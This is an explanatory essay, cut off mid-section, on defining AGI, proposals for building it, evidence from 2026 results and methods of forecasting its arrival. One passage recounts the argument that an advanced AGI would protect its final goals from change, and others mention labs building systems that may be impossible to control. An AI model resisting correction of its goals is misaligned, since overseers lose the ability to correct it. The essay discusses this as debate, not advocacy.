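# Whether AGI should be built, and whether anyone has a sound plan for building it safely

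## What is being asked, and what the main words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies are trying to build it, and people have argued for years about whether anyone should. They often conflate two questions: whether the good that AGI would probably do outweighs the harm, and whether anyone has a plan for building and using it that would avoid a catastrophe. But a person can think AGI is well worth having and also think that nobody yet knows how to make it safely.

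For most of that time AGI was hypothetical. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra itself met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived. Within hours the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

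On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay warning that no lab had made its systems controllable enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported his warning alongside others from the same week. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to build systems that would be difficult if not impossible to control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took the opposite view on the same day, saying "We can't pause" because China would not.

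### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) after the Astra launch. Applying this definition requires listing the kinds of work people are paid for, deciding how much each should count, and comparing people with the system on all of them while it works without human help. The definition doesn't specify whether physical work such as bricklaying counts. Fried describes a launch video in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game, and OpenAI said the model could also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. These are examples of paid work, but they don't show that Astra outperforms people at most of it. Whether such systems are "autonomous" is also in doubt. According to OpenAI figures that Fortune (2026)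 reported that week, a human stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents helping with OpenAI's own research four to eight hours.

Brockman did not rely much on the definition. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and noted that it no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports these remarks and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That may be too hasty, since a vague word can still have clear cases. But because Brockman uses the term so loosely, his statement is weak evidence that any particular threshold has been crossed.

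Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, defines intelligence by how a system works. His paper *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls it "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". His online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains that "insufficient" means the system is finite, is open to new information, and has to work in real time. A system that already has all the knowledge and computing power its goals require has no need to adapt. A table that lists the best move for every position in a chess endgame therefore has no intelligence on this definition, even though it plays perfectly. A system can also fail at a task and still count as intelligent, provided that it would have succeeded had the future resembled its past experience. Crosby and Shevlin, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), thought this went slightly too far and that success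 at tasks should count for more, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), including Marcus, is the most serious recent attempt at a measurable definition. It defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It scores ten broad abilities, among them reasoning, working memory and visual processing, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10%, and a system that reaches 100% is AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4% out of 10% for working memory, and zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to learn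 new things and keep them. The group warned that the total can mislead, because a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia, and that the equal weights are one choice among many. Both models are also old by late 2026, so the 57% can't be used to judge Astra.

The three definitions lead to different judgments of the same result. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, the proof adds nothing to the mathematics score, because GPT-5 already had all ten points. Under OpenAI's definition, it is one more piece of valuable work, of a kind that very few people do for a living. Under Wang's definition, judging the result requires knowing how the system found the proof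 and whether it would apply what it learned to the next problem.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested this sort of disagreement more systematically by applying different definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance could confirm the claim. Those based on a psychological profile or on the efficiency of learning did not, and economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that the systems were actually replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exact pattern deserves little weight. Still, the choice of definition determines when AGI counts as having arrived, and companies, investors and regulators all have a stake in that date. Hendrycks and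 colleagues mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft once treated AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. They object that a narrow technology, such as the iPhone, can also make billions.

From here on, AGI means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people, the plain sense given at the start, unless another definition is named. This is close to OpenAI's definition but doesn't refer to economic value.

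### Superintelligence, alignment and two kinds of plan

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. That is a much higher bar than AGI, and many of the gravest warnings are about systems that meet it. If AGI leads to superintelligence, it might do so through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from an AI that can do all of that research without people, which they say could come earlier or later than AGI. For example, a system might excel at AI research even though it has very poor memory of the previous week. So an announcement that AGI has arrived isn't enough to judge how close the more dangerous systems are, and evidence that AI still lacks some human ability is less reassuring than it seems.

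Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and to act on acceptable values, including in situations unlike those it was trained on. Most of the difficulty is in these unfamiliar situations, because developers can only test how a system behaves in situations they have thought of.

A building proposal describes how to make AGI. OpenAI's, roughly, is to train very large models with ever more computing power. A safety plan describes how to build and use AGI without catastrophe. Success at building AGI is not evidence that a safety plan is sound, since a method may produce AGI that nobody can control. If a building proposal fails, any safety plan written for that kind of system becomes largely irrelevant.

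### The sceptical claim

A sceptic can hold at the same time that no proposal for developing AGI has been shown to be right, that estimates of when it will come, such as "20 to 30 years", lack sound backing, and that neither supporters nor opponents of building AGI have yet made a persuasive case.

These claims should be judged separately. If Brockman is correct, at least one proposal for building AGI has worked, and an estimate of 20 to 30 years is wrong whatever its backing. The assertion about persuasive cases would be unaffected, because building AGI does not show that anyone should have built it. If he is wrong and nobody knows how to build AGI or when it will come, the promised benefits and the predicted dangers both become more doubtful, since both rest on guesses about a machine that nobody can describe. The lack of a persuasive case on either side also does not mean that the two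 sides are equally strong. If neither has proved its point, somebody still has to decide whether work continues in the meantime, and the sceptical claim does not address that decision.

### An early form of the dispute

Much of this was already under discussion in April 2012, when Luke Muehlhauser wrote to Wang. Muehlhauser was executive director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of AGI, and he published their letters as the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012). He wanted research on AI safety to speed up and research on AI capabilities to slow down, so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe. He complained that almost all the money and effort was going into capabilities.

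Wang thought the recommendation was wrong, and he first objected to Muehlhauser's definition of intelligence. Muehlhauser defined it as the capacity to use resources efficiently to achieve goals, which includes AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Under Wang's definition, AIXI is not intelligent because it never has to work with insufficient resources. He believed he could learn hardly anything from such agents about the systems he and his colleagues were building. Muehlhauser replied that his definition was broader and included Wang's systems as a special case, so the danger applied to them too.

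Their deeper disagreement was about goals. Muehlhauser relied on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an agent has a reason to keep its goals, because its future self is more likely to achieve them if it still has them. He concluded that an advanced AGI would protect its final goals, so people needed to get them right before switching it on. Wang answered that an adaptive system derives new goals from experience, and that these can drift away from the ones its designer gave it. He added that even a system with perfect goals could do damage through ignorance in an unfamiliar situation. In his view, nobody could guarantee a safe AGI by design. People would have to educate it, much as they educate children, and they would learn how by working with "baby AGIs". Until someone knew how to build an AGI, he argued, "there is no chance for us to know how to make it safe".

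Wang was blunt about the request to slow down, saying "I don't think anyone currently has the evidence or argument" to ask that of other researchers. Muehlhauser had tried an analogy with bird flu, asking whether mankind should also keep making the H5N1 virus deadlier on the grounds that more research brings more safety. He had also listed safety problems that he said mostly did not require knowing how to build an AGI, such as working out what people want. Wang never discussed the list. He ended the exchange the day after Muehlhauser last raised it, saying that each had made his beliefs clear.

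Some readers pointed out that Wang's doubts that safety research could succeed in advance looked like a reason to stop capability research, a conclusion he did not draw. If making an AGI is like raising a child, with no guarantee of how it turns out, then it sounds like "a really bad thing to be trying to do", as one commenter put it, and Wang had given no reason to carry on. Other readers defended him. One said that children mostly grow up to be average people, and that an AGI as good as an average person would do. Someone replied by asking how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. Another defender expected developers to have far more control over an AGI's upbringing than parents have over a child's, since they could watch its thoughts and raise it in a virtual world. A third thought that stopping might one day be the only prudent course, but that 2012 was too early.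 The same reader rejected the flu comparison because scientists knew a great deal about flu and next to nothing about AGI.

The reply that it was too early was probably the best of these in 2012, but it has aged the worst. A company that says it has reached AGI cannot also say that AGI is too remote to worry about, or argue, as Wang did, that safety has to wait until someone knows how to build it. Wang could still argue this, because today's models may not meet his definition. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which bears directly on the openness to new experience that he regards as essential. OpenAI cannot make the same argument, because its definition is economic. The people now asking for a slowdown also include OpenAI's chief scientist, who works with the systems in question, as nobody could in 2012. Whether what he and others have seen amounts to the evidence Wang found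 missing is a separate question.

A full justification for building AGI would need a method and some reason to think it works. It would also need a date for AGI's arrival, or at least a defensible range, because that determines how long people have to prepare. It would have to give evidence for each benefit and danger, and weigh them without assuming the answer through a choice such as counting only people now alive or counting everyone who might ever live. The standard of proof would have to suit a decision that may be impossible to undo. The justification would also include a safety plan, with grounds for believing that the plan's methods do what the developers hope. Last, it would have to show that building AGI now is better than the alternatives, including waiting and building something else.

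## Proposals for how to build AGI, and what has shown any of them right

Someone who says they know how to build AGI could support the claim with a theory that predicts success before the machine exists, as engineers calculate what load a bridge will carry before building it. They could also name milestones in advance and reach them on time, or build the machine itself. Building it would prove the claim, but too late to help anyone decide whether to fund the project or stop it. Milestones come earlier, but they are evidence only if reaching them makes AGI more likely, and researchers have never agreed on which ones do. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* proposed seven test scenarios as milestones, and researchers were still designing new sets in 2026.

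### OpenCog and its deadline

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel leads OpenCog, an open-source project. Its 2011 roadmap put "Full-On Human Level AGI" at 2019 to 2021.

OpenCog's design centres on the Atomspace, a shared store of knowledge in the form of a network of nodes and links. A link can join several nodes or point at another link, so the store can hold "birds fly" and also "Peter doubts that birds fly". Separate programs for logical inference, evolving small pieces of code and allocating attention all work on this network. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023), in *OpenCog Hyperon*, call the idea behind this cognitive synergy. They suggest that when the brain gets stuck on a problem, it moves the problem into another kind of memory, where a different way of learning can take over, and that OpenCog's programs should help each other in the same way.

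The roadmap started an argument on an internet forum. A sceptic who knew software better than AI thought that, even with the right idea, building an AGI with current programming tools would be like building an aeroplane with Neolithic ones. Another reader objected that people understand aeroplanes and Neolithic tools but not AGI design, so nobody could be confident about which tools an AGI required. The sceptic replied that OpenCog could succeed only if an AGI was simple enough for present-day programmers to write and the team had the right idea, and that it was vanishingly unlikely that both were true.

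An OpenCog developer said that published papers used intuitive arguments, mathematics and some experimental results to explain why the parts of the design should work. The developer conceded that this was not a formal proof but considered it good evidence. The developer also said that the design needed no major conceptual breakthrough, so building it would probably take no more than 20 years with adequate funding. Another participant gave the claim of AGI within a decade about a 12% chance of being true.

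The papers gave reasons to take the parts seriously, but the disputed claim was that the parts would work together at full size, and only a full-size system could have shown that. The project never built one, and the target years passed. Goertzel and his co-authors report that OpenCog had problems with scale and ease of use. When two developers connected it to a deep-learning library, it was much slower than modern neural-network software. Around 2020 the project's developers started rebuilding it almost from scratch, under the name Hyperon.

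The developer's estimate depended on funding, so missing the date doesn't refute the design. But the sceptic's worry about software proved largely right, and the team's idea is still untested. In *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu similarly call complex AGI architectures in general "partially implemented and inadequately tested".

### NARS

Wang had worked with Goertzel on OpenCog's predecessor, but his own proposal relies on a single technique. He argued in *From NARS to a Thinking Machine* that modules built on different theories will interpret the same data differently, and that when a system that combines them fails, it is hard to tell why. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) therefore treats learning, planning and perceiving as forms of reasoning in one logic.

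NARS gives every belief a frequency and a confidence. If *w* is the total amount of evidence and *w*⁺ the part in favour, the frequency is *w*⁺/*w* and the confidence is *w*/(*w* + 1). Confidence approaches 1 as evidence accumulates but never reaches it, so every belief can be revised. Suppose the system has inferred that Tweety is an animal, with frequency 1 and confidence 0.73, and an independent source then reports that Tweety is not, with frequency 0 and confidence 0.9. These confidences correspond to 2.7 and 9 units of evidence. Pooling them gives a frequency of 2.7/11.7, or 0.23, and a confidence of 11.7/12.7, or 0.92. The system now treats the statement as mostly false, and further inference slightly weakens the premises behind it, such as the belief that robins are birds.

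The system cannot follow up every belief, so it chooses each step at random, with high-priority items more likely to be picked. It adjusts the priorities with experience and deletes the lowest-priority items when memory fills up.

Wang planned to build NARS in four stages, beginning with simple statements and ending with reasoning about goals and actions. He reported that the first three were mostly finished and expected to complete the fourth in a few years. His main evidence was that the design follows from his definition of intelligence, which is based on what a system can learn to do. He treated vision and natural language as optional. The proposal is therefore hard to test against the definition of AGI used here, because a finished NARS could meet Wang's definition and still do very little of the work that people do.

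By 2016 the team had implemented most of the system, but the *AGI16 NARS Tutorial* (2016) acknowledged that the working examples "only cover simple cases". *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021) describes what its authors believed was the first use of NARS for visual reasoning in real time. The fourth stage still had problems in July 2026, when *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) described a paradox in the logic of goals and proposed an extension to deal with it. According to *DriftScript* (2026), few people outside a specialist community use NARS because its formal language is so hard to read and write. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) presents a way to translate ordinary language into programs that NARS can run, and its benchmark includes only examples whose programs give the expected answer when run. This is normal research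 on an unfinished theory, and it gives little reason to think that NARS is close to doing most cognitive work.

### LeCun's architecture and the Alberta Plan

In 2022, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton each proposed a route to AGI that does not depend on making language models larger. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

LeCun's paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an agent built around a world model, a module that predicts what will follow from a possible action. The model predicts a compressed description of the scene, so it can ignore details that nobody could foresee, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. A second module scores each predicted outcome by how undesirable it is, and the agent looks for the actions with the lowest expected score. The Alberta Plan, by Sutton and colleagues, sets out twelve steps towards an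 agent that learns continually from its own experience, with no separate training period, and tries to get as much reward as it can. The early steps concern learning methods that keep adapting, and later ones add a world model and planning.

The case for both plans rests mostly on arguments about what intelligence requires and what current systems lack. Neither man promised quick results. In a 2024 interview LeCun expected his programme to need "at least a decade and probably much more", and he has advised people to distrust anyone, himself included, who claims to have the secret of AGI and to be able to deliver it in ten years. Sutton, also in 2024, gave a 25% chance that people would understand intelligence by 2030, which is not quite the same as building it. Four years without AGI are therefore little evidence against either plan, though they don't support either one.

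### Scaling was a bet

Scaling means training general learning systems with ever more computing power. A language model starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers. The training program has it predict the next word of a text, adjusts the numbers to make the correct word more likely, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Wei, in *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, a talk he gave as a researcher at OpenAI, adds a second form, in which a model works through problems in writing and training reinforces the reasoning that leads to good answers. He says models could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019, and by 2024 could program and do mathematics at competition level.

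This approach relies on the observation that a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as computing power grows, roughly in proportion to *C*^(−α), where *C* is the amount of computation. With α at 0.05, about the value that OpenAI researchers reported in 2020, ten times as much computation cuts the error by about 11%. But this is a curve fitted to past results, and no known law guarantees that it will continue. Nor can anyone tell from the curve how low the error has to be before a model can draft a contract or prove a theorem. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) highlights that models improve smoothly overall but gain particular abilities unexpectedly. Nobody could have concluded from the curve that more computation would produce AGI, so a company that spent heavily on this approach was betting that it would.

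Pachocki gives a similar account of OpenAI's decision. Around 2017, after seeing "consistent returns to scaling" in several projects, the company decided to seek far more computing power than it had planned to use. The projects included robotics, systems that learned by playing against themselves, and an early kind of language model. The language work led to GPT, but he calls it the most notable of the three only "in retrospect". At the time, OpenAI had evidence that scaling helped but did not know for sure which project would matter most.

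Pachocki still calls large training runs "experiments", because the results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Developers choose the data, the algorithm and the amount of computation, but nobody can fully describe how the resulting system works overall. He adds that the results become harder to interpret as the systems improve, and that no satisfactory theory of how they generalise exists or is likely to exist soon without help from more powerful AI. So by the chief scientist's own account, scaling has never had a theory that predicts success, which leaves its past results as the case for it.

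### What the results of 2026 settle

The record improved a great deal in 2026. LifeArchitect.ai (2026), in *The Memo*, reported that on 19 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Mathematicians had failed to settle the conjecture since it was posed in 1939. It concerns maps defined by polynomials, such as the one that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). The Jacobian determinant, calculated from a map's derivatives, measures how the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map always reverses the first. Finding a counterexample was very hard, but mathematicians can check one fairly easily by calculating the determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same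 place. The Millennium Prize proof that OpenAI announced in September was a second result of this kind.

The evidence from AI research is more mixed, because people still often stepped in to help OpenAI's research agents with longer tasks. Pachocki expects progress to continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, based on internal results that outsiders cannot examine.

For software, some of the most telling evidence comes from work on an alternative to scaling. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel (2026) writes that many people he met at the AGI-26 conference were asking teams of AI agents to turn research papers, including his own, into a working AGI. His group's latest system, OmegaClaw, combines language models with Hyperon's knowledge network, and he describes it as "not yet an AGI". He also wants agents to build ten test environments, including a maze and a virtual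 science laboratory, because his group still lacks a proper set of tests for general intelligence. More than a decade after OpenCog's roadmap, its successor relies on language models both as components and to write code.

These results make it hard to argue that scaling produces only systems that repeat what people have already written. They also weaken the first part of the sceptical claim, that nobody has shown any proposal for building AGI to be right. That was fair to say in 2012, but by late 2026 scaling had passed milestones that most researchers would once have thought far off, and no other proposal had a comparable record.

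It is less clear whether scaling is enough for AGI. Pachocki says that current algorithms generally improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones, and mathematics is among the easiest intellectual work to measure. A model could therefore be excellent at proofs but much worse at running a school or judging which research project deserves ten years of work. But he also says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics by concentrating on it and has chosen not to, so its mathematical results are not simply the product of a special effort. People contributed to some of those results, however, which makes them weaker evidence of what a model could do alone.

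Goertzel still thinks another method is needed. In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*, he said that AGI in 2026 was possible but not probable, and that scaling current language models further would probably not deliver it. He pointed to LeCun's world models and his own Hyperon as alternatives. He thinks human-level intelligence has many interdependent parts, and that a single large network is too simple to supply them all. OmegaClaw's knowledge network is meant to provide some of what he thinks is missing, including long-term memory and a sense of self. Sutton's emphasis on continual learning points to a similar gap. GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories is consistent with the objection, though that model is now old.

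Goertzel has at least proposed a way to test his view. His team would add one mechanism at a time to a system and compare the new version with the old under matched conditions. To see whether two mechanisms work better together, they would also run the system with neither, with each alone and with both. If a language model with Hyperon's network clearly beat the same model without it on unfamiliar problems, and kept its lead as the model grew, this would be good evidence that scaling alone is not enough. Goertzel admits that the improvement cycle he hopes for "remains to be demonstrated".

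Even a clear result might not end the argument, because supporters of scaling can count almost any improvement as part of it. Pachocki regards new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling". If a laboratory improved a system by adding a better memory, he could count that as scaling, while Goertzel could count it as proof that scaling was not enough. The narrower claim that more computation alone will produce AGI is easier to test, and the results of 2026 have not established it.

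None of this evidence bears on whether the resulting system would be safe. Wang told Muehlhauser in 2012 that an AGI's intelligence comes mainly from its design and is "morally neutral", since systems with the same design could have very different goals. Scaling could succeed without a theory because people can check a proof or run a program after training. They cannot check a system's behaviour in unfamiliar situations the same way.

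## How dates for AGI are estimated, and how well they are supported

No theory predicts whether scaling will produce AGI, so nobody can use scaling to calculate when AGI will arrive. Forecasters rely on indirect evidence, such as researchers' opinions, the time other ambitious projects took, the computing power of the human brain and the speed at which AI systems are improving. Their dates run from 2027 into the next century, partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they are forecasting different things. If Brockman is right, AGI arrived in September 2026, but most forecasters have something more demanding in mind.

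### Asking researchers

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Half named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

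For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, that year was 2047. A smaller group, asked when machines could take over every occupation, gave 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues did not know why they were 69 years apart. The answers also depended on the form of the question. People who named years for fixed probabilities put the "every task" milestone 17 years away, in about 2040, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away, in about 2057. The 2047 date is a compromise between the two, and nobody knows which form of question gives better forecasts.

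The answers are also inconsistent. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, by 2050. That is three years later than their date for AI being able to do every task, which would include solving such a problem. OpenAI announced such a proof in September 2026, 24 years ahead of the forecast. Respondents had expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. A 50% date leaves room for an earlier arrival, so one miss doesn't refute a forecast. But of the 39 tasks in the survey, these were the two that researchers had placed furthest in the future.

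The headline date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and researchers seem to have been reacting to a striking product more than to anything they had worked out. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey in which a small group of researchers answered for a second time and moved their date from 2062 to 2076, though chance could explain the change.

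A newer survey, from the Forecasting Research Institute, has a better definition. The institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. According to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), the panel defines AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person would cost. The panel's median date was 2050. The institute collected these answers between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before the year's big mathematical results and before Astra. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel had already raised its expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

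Even careful surveys are easy to misreport. The institute asked panellists to guess what share of their fellow panellists would say, in 2030, that a "rapid progress" scenario had come closest to the truth. The average guess was 23%, which the institute's report first presented as the probability of rapid progress. According to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute changed the wording after critics pointed out that the question had not asked for a probability.

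### Seventy years of "twenty years away"

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. More than a third of the forecasters expected it roughly 15 to 25 years from when they were writing. Experts' predictions resembled those of amateurs, and predictions whose dates had not yet passed resembled those that had already failed. A likely explanation is that 20 years is close enough to interest an audience but distant enough that the forecaster will rarely have to answer for the prediction. OpenCog's developers, by contrast, named a date less than ten years away and missed it.

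According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), when the computer scientist Donald Michie polled the audience of a London lecture series in 1972, most of them thought something like human-level AI would take at least 50 years. Their forecast of 2022 or later was much better than those of most of the experts in Armstrong and Sotala's collection.

Some survey evidence supported the figure of "20 to 30 years" that people used in the early 2010s. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) contains the questionnaire from a 2012–2013 survey, which defined high-level machine intelligence as AI able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by 2040, about 27 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala's results are a good reason to give such a number little weight, but not to think that AGI is further away. If a technology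 takes 75 years to arrive and people are excited about it throughout, most of their predictions of "20 years" will be wrong, but the last few will be right.

### Base rates

A forecaster can also ignore opinion and estimate from how often similar things have happened. The simplest version uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Laplace imagined applying it to the sunrise, knowing nothing about the sun except how many days it has risen.

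To apply it to AGI, count each year since 1956, when the field began, as a failed trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 failed, the chance for 2022 was 1/67, and so on. The chance that every year up to 2036 fails is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is then 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.

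Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* works through this calculation and rejects it. If someone had used the same rule in 1956, before any trials, it would have given a 1/2 chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance (1 − 1/11) within ten years. Those odds are unreasonably high for a hugely ambitious project about which the forecaster knows nothing else. The answer also changes if the forecaster counts months as trials instead of years, although nothing about AI has changed.

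Davidson, who wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy, keeps the structure of the rule but replaces the 2 with a number *m*, so that after *N* failures the chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *m*). The chance in the first year is then 1/*m*, which the forecaster has to choose by looking at comparable cases. Davidson gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Such fields have sometimes succeeded within a few decades, as with the atom bomb. He thought AGI deserved at least a 5% chance in its first 50 years, which makes *m* at most about 1,000. He also gave some weight to technologies that transformed all of society. He counted two in human history, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, which suggested an *m* of at least 100.

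He settled on roughly 300, which gives a chance of AGI by 2036 of 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. After adjusting for the rapid growth in AI researchers and computing power, he estimated an 8% chance by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He defined AGI as AI that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and for no more money.

Davidson acknowledges that these numbers depend on subjective judgements and that other people would have chosen differently. The larger weakness is that he deliberately left out how good AI systems are. If the simple version is updated to the end of 2025, there have been 69 failures, so with the same *m* the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 1 − 368/379, about 3%. This method counts the five years in which language models went from writing shaky paragraphs to programming against AGI exactly as much as any five years in the 1970s. The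 calculation does answer the common argument that AGI is very unlikely soon because nobody has built it yet. Davidson found that the failure to build AGI by 2020 could not by itself justify a probability below 5% for 2036. A lower estimate needed a further reason to think AGI exceptionally hard.

### The brain as a yardstick

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to use more of what people knew about AI. In her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, she asked when companies could afford enough computation to train an AI that would transform the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

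She estimated that the human brain performs around 10¹⁵ operations per second, and used this to estimate how much computation it would take to train a comparable system with the methods of 2020. One estimate assumed that a machine needs about as much computation as a brain performs between birth and adulthood, roughly 10²⁴ operations. Another assumed that training would have to repeat the whole of evolution, which would take roughly 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to estimates between these two, which were based on scaling up existing neural networks to the size of a brain. She then projected how fast computation would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve and how much companies would spend. Her forecast date was the year in which companies could first afford a large enough training run, and her median was around 2050.

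Her highest anchor is 10¹⁷ times her lowest, so her estimate depended heavily on the weights she gave them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objected in 2021 that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the brain hardly constrains the estimate. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and got a date of about 2010.

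The clearest error in Cotra's model was the assumption that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the halving time for language models had been about eight months. Starting in 2020, 12 halvings would take until 2050 at one every two and a half years, but only until 2028 at one every eight months. The comparison is rough, because Ho and colleagues measured progress in predicting text and Cotra needed progress towards something much broader. Still, changing this one assumption could move the result by decades. By August 2022, Cotra had brought her own median forward to 2040, partly because she had decided that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough.

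### Multiplying the conditions

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders reached a very different answer in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely* (2023). They listed ten things that all had to happen for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043, estimated the chance of each given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the chances together.

| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
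| AGIs can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Good, cheap robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail the work | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |

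The product is 0.4%. This method lets a critic see exactly where to disagree. But a long list of moderately doubtful steps always produces a tiny number, even if the forecaster has been only slightly too pessimistic about each. The steps also depend on one another. Cheap AGIs that learn faster than people could help design the robots and the chip factories, so anyone who grants the first three conditions should assign higher probabilities to the fourth and fifth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant their figures to be conditional in this way, but 60% and 46% look low for a world that already has such machines.

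Three years later, the software conditions look much better, though GPT-5's lack of long-term memory leaves some doubt about the one on learning. The cost condition, which they thought least likely, has fared best. When METR, a non-profit that tests how capable AI systems are, measured AI on software tasks in 2025, most successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost. That makes their 16% estimate hard to defend, though it doesn't show that a whole AGI could run for $25 an hour. Companies have built data centres on an enormous scale, while robots have advanced less.

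Treating the first three conditions as certain raises the product from 0.4% to about 10%. Also removing robots and chip production, which AGI in the sense used here doesn't need, raises it to 38%, which is the chance that nothing derails the work. So the "less than 1%" estimate was largely a forecast about cheap robots and chip factories, combined with a pessimistic view of software. It doesn't seriously conflict with an early date for AI that does most cognitive work.

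### Extending the trend in task length

METR also supplied the measurement that most recent forecasts start from. Its researchers record how long human experts need for a set of software tasks, and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that this length doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. A new model, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours in February, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low.

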